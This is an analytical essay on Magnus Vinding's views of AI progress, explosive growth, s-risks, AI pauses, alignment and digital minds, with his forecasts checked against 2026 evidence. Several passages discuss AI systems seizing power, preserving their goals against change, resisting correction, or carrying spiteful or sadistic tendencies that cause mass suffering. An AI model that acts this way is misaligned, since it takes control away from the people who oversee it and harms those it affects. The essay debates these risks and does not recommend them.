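| Forecast | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a 20 percent chance that self-improving AI makes the economy double in under a year | 2022, no deadline | Open |
| Less than a 10 percent chance that US or world GDP more than doubles by 2027 | 2023–24 | No doubling |
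| AI's relative rate of progress likely to slow within a few years | 2023–24 | Progress sped up |

The first of Vinding's three reasons for expecting AI to slow down was cost. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser had calculated in 2022 that if the computing power used for the largest models kept growing at its average rate since 2012, a training run would cost more than US GDP by 2026. Vinding thought the growth in computing power had been slowing since about 2018.

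He also expected memory to hold AI back. The computing power used for large language models had been growing about 750-fold every two years, while the capacity and speed of memory had grown at most twofold. Finally, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that developers would run out of high-quality text to train on, probably before 2026.

Vinding thought each of these alone was enough to suggest a slowdown, though he allowed that engineers might get around the memory problem, or that AI might generate good training data itself. He predicted a lower *rate* of improvement, so large absolute gains wouldn't have proved him wrong.

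### The argument over explosive growth

Vinding's Forum profile lists 32 comments on the 2022 post. Many came from the commenter who accepted Model 2's main claims but still expected an explosion because AI workers would be much easier to multiply than human ones.

This commenter attributed the slowdown to richer societies having fewer children, which broke a feedback loop. For most of history, more output had fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output further. AI could restore this loop, because companies can turn money into more AI workers. Vinding called this by far the most plausible way for growth to explode, but he still doubted it, because so many AI workers would need a huge amount of new hardware, and hardware progress was slowing.

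The commenter replied that chips don't have to get better if we can build many more of them by opening more mines and factories, while better software gets more out of each chip. Vinding answered that such expansion gets expensive without efficiency gains, which have driven much of past growth and helped pay for further investment.

They then disagreed about what we can infer from current trends. Vinding noted that the number of industrial robots was growing by about 12 percent a year. He argued that if robots became the main workforce and each new worker contributed fewer innovations than the last, the economy would still grow by less than 12 percent a year. The commenter thought this was like predicting the spread of fusion power from the number of fusion plants today, because people start building a new technology much faster once it becomes better than the old one.

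The commenter gave an example in which the tools we now use to automate some kind of work improve by 5 percent a year, and their use grows by 10 percent. A newer technology is still worse but improves by 20 percent a year. When it overtakes the old tools, growth in automation should rise from 10 percent to more than 20. Vinding replied that robots, unlike fusion plants, have been overtaking people at one task after another for decades. If companies build robots in proportion to each small improvement, growth in automation won't jump suddenly.

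The dispute over innovations per head depends on the same question. If the number of AI researchers doubles every year while each produces 40 percent fewer ideas than the year before, their total output still grows by 20 percent a year, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the number of researchers grows by only 12 percent a year, any decline in output per researcher makes total output grow by less than 12 percent. Falling productivity per head therefore can't rule out an explosion unless we also know how fast the workforce can grow.

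The commenter also doubted the claim that we have picked the low-hanging fruit. Someone around the year 0 could have said the same about farming, cities and trade, and been wrong about the future. Vinding thought the cases differed, because nobody at that time had reached ultimate limits like the speed of light and then seen growth decline across three doublings.

By the end, the commenter accepted falling growth rates as significant evidence for Vinding's view and called the decline in innovations per head the strongest challenge to an explosion. The commenter also agreed that building more hardware wouldn't be enough without a stream of new ideas. Vinding agreed that AI and robots would eventually match humans at the work that matters for growth. The remaining question was whether this would happen gradually enough for the economy to keep growing at familiar rates.

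The commenter made the stronger argument about robots, since a trend in today's machines is weak evidence about machines that could do nearly any job. Vinding had a stronger point when he asked why growth had slowed despite decades of automation. The commenter's answer works only if future AI can do much more than past machines and arrives quickly.

### AI progress sped up

On that last point, events since 2022 have contradicted Vinding. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The longest time horizon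 was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. METR had estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025, so the relative rate of progress, which Vinding expected to fall, has risen.

METR also studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range: 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so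 outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

Anthropic's speedup may also have a less dramatic explanation. In November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI's models had gone through a similar doubling of pace in 2024. That was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic may have gone through the same change a year later. On this view, each company sped up once, and AI's help with research had little to do with it.

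The evidence from pretraining bears more directly on Vinding's worry about data, because if a shortage of text were holding models back, we would expect to see it there. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, all tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

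The LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks, in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI was mostly catching up. In gw's view, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once, with a lot of unused computing power available. If so, the recent pace may not last. The slow progress in pretraining before 2026 also looks somewhat like the slowdown Vinding predicted. But overall capabilities kept improving in those years, partly because companies had found other ways to train their models.

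One of those ways is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture this second stage of training. Progress in the two stages can diverge. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, OpenAI's loss data show a break in the trend but two broad indices of AI capability don't. To explain the gap, METR hypothesises that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

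These explanations differ on why progress sped up and how long it will last, but none supports the idea of a slowdown. Vinding was probably right that computing power couldn't keep growing as it had after 2012, since no company has spent anything like the US GDP on a training run. But he wrongly assumed that progress in capabilities would slow too. Developers found better methods, including some close to the exceptions he had mentioned.

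Vinding hasn't revisited the forecast in his later Forum posts. In a January 2025 post, he asked whether DeepSeek-R1, a new Chinese reasoning model, was already better than OpenAI's o3 at the same running cost. His posts since then, up to May 2026, are about cluelessness and his new book.

### The economy did not explode

Vinding's forecast about GDP has done much better. An economy would have to grow by about 15 percent a year to double between early 2023 and the end of 2027. The US and world economies each grew by about 3 percent in 2023 and again in 2024, and neither appears to have approached 15 percent since.

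This forecast was easy to get right, though. Someone who gave a doubling a 10 percent chance would have put 90 percent on no doubling, and someone who gave it a 1 percent chance would have put 99 percent, so the result barely helps us choose between them. Besides, most people who expect an explosion think it will come only after AI can do nearly all the work that people do.

AI improved faster than Vinding expected, but economic growth stayed ordinary. Model 2 predicts this, because better thinking doesn't remove the other bottlenecks. However, we would also see this if companies needed time to put AI to use, or if AI still couldn't do enough of the work. A few years of data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

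Evidence from AI research tests bottlenecks more directly, because AI already does much of the work there. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest bottleneck views, including some that economists have endorsed. He thinks computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable".

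The arithmetic supports his caution. Research can go twice as fast only if the parts that can't speed up take no more than half of the original time. METR's estimate, if correct, rules out a share above one half but is consistent with any smaller share. This inference also assumes that AI's help caused the whole increase, which METR doesn't claim.

The shortage of memory chips in 2026 gives Vinding some support. Chip factories plainly can't expand as fast as AI companies would like.

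But he described a somewhat different memory problem. He worried that memory was too slow to keep up with processors inside large AI systems, while the shortage is about how many chips factories can make. The shortage also didn't stop AI progress from speeding up in the same year. AI companies can outbid other buyers for a while, but if they keep growing, there will be fewer chips left to take from everyone else, and their growth will depend more on how quickly manufacturers can build new factories.

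## What does he think people should do about AI, s-risks and digital minds?

If a sudden takeoff is unlikely, the future may not depend on getting one superintelligent system right. Vinding therefore wants people who care about preventing suffering to look well beyond AI safety research. He argued much of this in a reply to Lukas Gloor, who shares his concern about s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) but thinks AI should come first.

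### Should AI come first?

Gloor set out his view in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks. His main premise is that smarter-than-human AI would transform the world and would plausibly be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals. People who influence those goals early could therefore affect the future for a very long time. Gloor thought this should matter both to people who want to prevent suffering and to those who hope for a utopia.

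Vinding replied point by point in 2018 in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. He complained that Gloor switched between a broad claim and a narrow one. The broad claim was that some outgrowth of information technology, possibly many interacting systems, will shape the future more than biological humans do. Vinding found this plausible but thought it hardly differed from saying that we should try to influence the long-term future. He didn't think it followed that we should concentrate on the goals of a few AI systems, or on scenarios where software causes explosive growth.

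Gloor's premise about goals fills part of this gap. If powerful AI systems keep their goals, their early design matters even when there are many of them. But with many systems, the outcome also depends on how they trade, bargain and fight with one another, which nobody can settle by designing one of them well.

They also disagreed about timing. Gloor put the chance that machines will surpass human intelligence this century above 15 percent, even on very conservative assumptions. He cited a survey of leading AI researchers whose median estimate was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050. Vinding objected that the survey defined human-level AI as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, but that professions change. Almost everyone farmed a few centuries ago. He argued that as machines take over today's jobs, people will move into work that machines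 can't yet do.

This makes the date vague, but an AI system doesn't have to master every new profession before it becomes dangerous. In 2018, Vinding also doubted that trial-and-error learning, which had produced superhuman Go and chess players, would bring machines much closer to the full range of human abilities. Companies now use that kind of learning to train general-purpose models, and progress has sped up. Gloor's advice to prepare early looks better today than Vinding's doubts about the pace of progress.

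Gloor also argued that even if AI research stalled, engineers might one day copy the computations of a human brain onto a computer. They could then make a hundred copies of the best AI scientists and run them fast enough to do years of research in weeks. Vinding's argument about bottlenecks applies here too, because the copies would need a lot of hardware, but progress could still speed up after a slow start.

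Vinding's point about opportunity cost doesn't depend on any of these forecasts. Even if AI is extremely important, someone still has to show that working on it prevents more suffering than the alternatives. He doubted that anyone had found the best thing to work on, and he wanted more research into priorities because there may be serious risks nobody has thought of yet. That's reasonable, but if powerful AI arrives soon and is then hard to redirect, people who spend twenty years comparing causes may finish too late.

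### Can we decide in advance what AI should want?

Gloor's premise also depends on people being able to give an AI system goals worth preserving. In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding (2018) argues that nobody can do this precisely, even in principle. AI alignment usually means getting powerful AI to do what humans want, and he sees two problems with that.

One is that humans want incompatible things. Some people think the ideal future population is zero, while many classical utilitarians want it to be enormous. No single goal can satisfy both, so the best we can hope for is a compromise.

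The other problem, that human preferences are incomplete, would remain even if an AI served only one person. A brain can't hold enough information to represent everyone on Earth who matters morally, let alone to specify what should happen in every future dilemma. We could guess what the person would say, but a little new information can reverse someone's view. Vinding switched from classical to negative utilitarianism after reading a modest number of new arguments. He compares us to our ancestors ten million years ago, whose preferences would have been no guide to settling space.

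The argument from limited information proves less than he suggests, because a short rule can cover countless cases. Someone who knows how to add can answer sums they have never seen, and "minimise extreme suffering" ranks many outcomes that nobody has imagined. But a short rule can't settle cases where its own terms are unclear, such as whether an unfamiliar state of mind counts as suffering. His example of people changing their minds is stronger, because it shows that the rule itself may change.

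Vinding still thinks it makes sense to work on making machines safe. He expects rough rules that people with different values can accept, and he calls a machine that gives us precise control over the future a "pipe dream". Much alignment work has more modest aims. An AI system that accepts correction and doesn't try to seize power would be useful even if nobody could say exactly what goals it should have in a thousand years.

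### What he recommends instead

Vinding (2022) points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that AI could dominate the future in very different ways. The dominant minds might be machine-learning software, computer copies of human brains, or humans who have gradually replaced parts of their brains with technology. They might hold about as much power as an elected government, or far more than any dictator has ever had. They might take decades or even centuries to take over, and power might stay spread across many systems.

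Someone could accept all this and still focus on the fast scenarios because more seems to be at stake in them. Vinding replies that slow growth can also end in lock-in, where values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. He adds that we may even have a better chance of improving the outcome, and of avoiding accidental harm, when events move slowly. He thinks it isn't obvious that fast scenarios deserve more attention, though he doesn't claim that slow ones do.

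He gives a similar reply to people who would focus on a single dominant system because influencing it would achieve so much. They would have to know in advance which system will win. If influencing the winner were worth a hundred times as much as ordinary influence, but we had only a 1 percent chance of picking it, the advantage would disappear. However, safety researchers don't always have to pick one system, because a training method that works for one company's models may work for another's.

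Vinding prefers to influence many systems at once, through the institutions, laws, widely shared values, diplomatic relations and collective knowledge that affect how everyone builds and uses AI. He also recommends building up money and a larger movement that people can use later, when they understand the problem better. In his 2024 post on pausing AI, he adds two more specific priorities: persuading more people to take s-risks seriously, and "worst-case AI safety", which tries to rule out the most horrific outcomes even if other safety measures fail. So he doesn't reject technical work, but doesn't think it should be the default.

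Some researchers who work on s-risks think technical work should have a larger role. They point out that an agent keeps pursuing its goals in many different circumstances. We can't predict what the world will look like centuries after AI takes over, but we may be able to predict that an AI with spiteful or sadistic tendencies would be dangerous in almost any world. Preventing such tendencies during training could therefore reduce s-risks without a detailed forecast, whereas changing human values does little in the long run if humans lose control.

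These researchers also warn that ordinary alignment work can make some s-risks worse. An AI indifferent to human values might have no reason to keep anyone alive, whereas one that almost shares them might keep vast numbers of people alive but get something essential about their welfare wrong. Preventing such a "near miss" takes knowledge of how AI systems work, which advocates for better institutions may not have. But the researchers admit that it may be too early to say which safeguards future systems will need.

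The value of Vinding's advice on values also depends on whether changes in values last. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised this problem in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025). Extinction is permanent, he pointed out, but a change in values or institutions may fade unless something locks it in. MacAskill replied that he thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. For example, AI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely or keep a ruler alive forever.

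This puts two of Vinding's views in tension. The slower AI develops, the longer a change in values may have to last before lock-in. If the change lost a fifth of its effect every decade, only about 11 percent would remain after a century. Savings can keep their value for longer, so slow AI development favours his advice to build up resources over his advice to change values.

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI, argued in the Tremlett debate that if misaligned superintelligence is close, work on the long-term direction of society won't have time to produce results. That objection has become stronger since 2022, because AI has advanced faster than Vinding expected.

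### Would an AI pause help?

Advocates of an AI pause want to stop the development of more capable AI until safety research and governance catch up. In his 2024 post, Vinding says people can reasonably support this cause, but he thinks most of its advocates are overconfident. He considers it very uncertain whether any realistic pause would do more good than harm, and doubts that campaigning for one is among the best ways to reduce suffering.

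His larger complaint is that discussing AI in terms of "doom" overlooks the suffering humans could cause on a huge scale while in control. In these discussions, humanity either loses control of AI and goes extinct, which is bad, or keeps control, which is good. A person's "p(doom)" is the probability they give to the bad outcome. Vinding says this picture isn't accurate even as a first approximation, given the moral failings of humans and the competitive pressures that would exist in many futures, whoever is in charge.

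He cites Brian Tomasik, who gives only a 52 percent probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. Vinding concludes that avoiding horrific human-controlled outcomes is roughly as urgent as avoiding horrific AI-controlled ones.

In 2025, a commenter on the EA Forum objected that Vinding doesn't justify this equality. The commenter thought superintelligent AI would probably cause suffering on a much larger scale, because it would be much more powerful than humanity.

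The complaint about the missing justification is correct. Two futures being equally bad doesn't make them equally urgent to work on unless they are also about equally likely. Suppose that a human-controlled future and an AI-controlled future would each contain 10 units of expected suffering, and that humans have an 80 percent chance of losing control. AI-controlled futures then account for 8 of the 10 units expected overall, and human-controlled futures for 2. If the worst outcomes were equally easy to prevent in both, preventing the AI-controlled ones would be about four times as urgent.

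The commenter's argument about power is weaker. Humans who kept control of superintelligent AI could use its power to cause suffering on the same scale. An AI takeover also might not cause lasting suffering. If unconscious machines killed every human and animal, the catastrophe would be total, but no one would be left to suffer.

Vinding's argument doesn't require the two dangers to be equally urgent. In the same example, a pause that cut the chance of losing control from 80 to 50 percent would leave the expected total at 10 units. If human control isn't much better than AI control, making it more likely does little to reduce suffering. But Tomasik's figure doesn't show that the two kinds of control are about equally bad. He could be nearly undecided about which is worse and still believe that one is far worse. Finding out which would then be very valuable.

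A pause could also help in a way this calculation leaves out, by giving people time to make both kinds of future less dangerous, for example by keeping factory farming out of space. The commenter similarly said that a halt would keep our options open.

Another commenter worried that rival groups would use the pause to catch up. More of them would then be ready to build powerful AI when it ended, and conflict between their systems could cause enormous suffering. The advocate replied that a proper moratorium would make such research taboo, as eugenics is now, and that the superpowers could enforce it against countries that refused to join.

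But strict enforcement has its own dangers. Nora Belrose, whose *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* Vinding recommends as a critical view, thinks a global pause is unlikely to achieve its aims. She also thinks the powers needed to enforce one would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which could be one of the human-controlled horrors that Vinding fears. The risks that a weak pause might increase competition and a strong one might concentrate power support his view that the overall effect is uncertain, but they don't show that the harms outweigh the benefits.

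### Consciousness and digital minds

How bad an AI-controlled future could be depends partly on whether machines can feel anything. Gloor wrote that defining superintelligence as AI far smarter than human experts in virtually all respects leaves open whether such a system would be conscious. Vinding disagrees, and devotes a chapter of *Reflections on Intelligence* to the question. He thinks an unconscious system couldn't surpass humans in wisdom or in the science of mind.

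One way to defend this is to imagine a researcher who has never felt anything. The researcher could study every brain scan and description of pain, but would have no experience to compare them with. If understanding suffering includes knowing what it is like, the researcher would lack something every human has. This might also limit the researcher's wisdom, since wise decisions often depend on knowing how bad an experience would be.

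AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026 without anyone first having to establish whether they were conscious. This makes it harder to believe that abstract reasoning requires a mind like ours, but it hardly affects Vinding's narrower claim. A computer can check a proof line by line without needing to feel anything, but there is no similar check for a description of an experience, so we couldn't easily tell whether an AI understood pain or had only learned to write about it convincingly.

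But his claim does little to rule out a takeover. An unconscious system could still surpass humans at designing weapons, writing software or persuading people. Humans might understand suffering more deeply than the system does and still lose control of the future.

The claim also doesn't settle whether digital minds can suffer. Some of them may suffer if they can be conscious. Vinding thinks that if digital minds can't be conscious, no digital system will ever surpass us in every respect, but machines may still become extremely powerful. In his essay on alignment, he says that we can learn very little from our present preferences about the value of alien states of consciousness, so even if we knew that a digital mind had experiences, we might not know how good or bad they were.

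Others are more willing to give a number. In the Tremlett debate, MacAskill said there was at least an 80 percent chance that there would be many conscious AIs if AI took over. Colbourn doubted this because AI shares no biology or evolutionary history with us. Another participant replied that the octopus seems to be conscious, although its last common ancestor with us was a simple worm. Either consciousness evolved more than once, or a very basic nervous system is enough for it.

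The octopus is good evidence that consciousness doesn't require a history much like ours. It is weaker evidence about computers, because an octopus still has living nerve cells. Another participant, David Manheim, pointed out that unconscious systems might be simpler and more useful, so companies might have no reason to build conscious ones even if they could.

Vinding doesn't think this uncertainty is a reason to ignore digital minds. Bostrom's estimates of how much life the universe could sustain are vastly higher if minds can run on computers. The gap is so large that even if there is only a one in a million chance that digital minds can suffer, they could account for most of the expected amount of future life capable of suffering. Someone who accepts this way of counting should worry about digital suffering even if they are far from sure that it is possible.

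### Could our choices affect aliens?

In *Cosmic AI safety* (2024), Vinding argues that much of our long-term impact may come from our effects on civilisations beyond Earth. AI could spread from Earth with whatever values people had locked into it, and might then cooperate with other civilisations or fight them.

This doesn't require aliens to be nearby now. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old and may support new life for hundreds of billions of years more, so other civilisations may appear later. On Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, several civilisations expand through space until they meet. Aliens are likely to be close in only one of Vinding's main scenarios, where a quiet alien power already rules our region. Another scenario needs no contact, because on some decision theories, choosing to cooperate is evidence that similar minds far away will do the same, which counts as influencing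 them.

Vinding admits that all this is speculative, and he mostly recommends more research. He also suggests treating any other civilisations that exist with humility, and exploring how to design AI systems that would deal well with them.

One commenter agreed that we will affect such civilisations but doubted that we can ever tell whether for better or worse, which is the problem of cluelessness on an even larger scale. Vinding replied that it would be a remarkable coincidence if all the considerations balanced exactly. He argued that if the considerations we know about favour one action, and unknown ones are equally likely to point either way, we should act on the ones we know.

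Another commenter answered that a person can be undecided without believing that the odds are exactly even. Someone might put the chance that an action helps between 40 and 60 percent. A small new argument could move that range to between 41 and 61 percent, which still doesn't show whether the action is more likely to help than to harm. Vinding insisted that complete agnosticism would be a coincidence however one expresses it, but a wide range doesn't require the odds to balance exactly. His stronger point is that better evidence, concepts or AI tools might one day narrow the range, which is a reason to keep studying the question.
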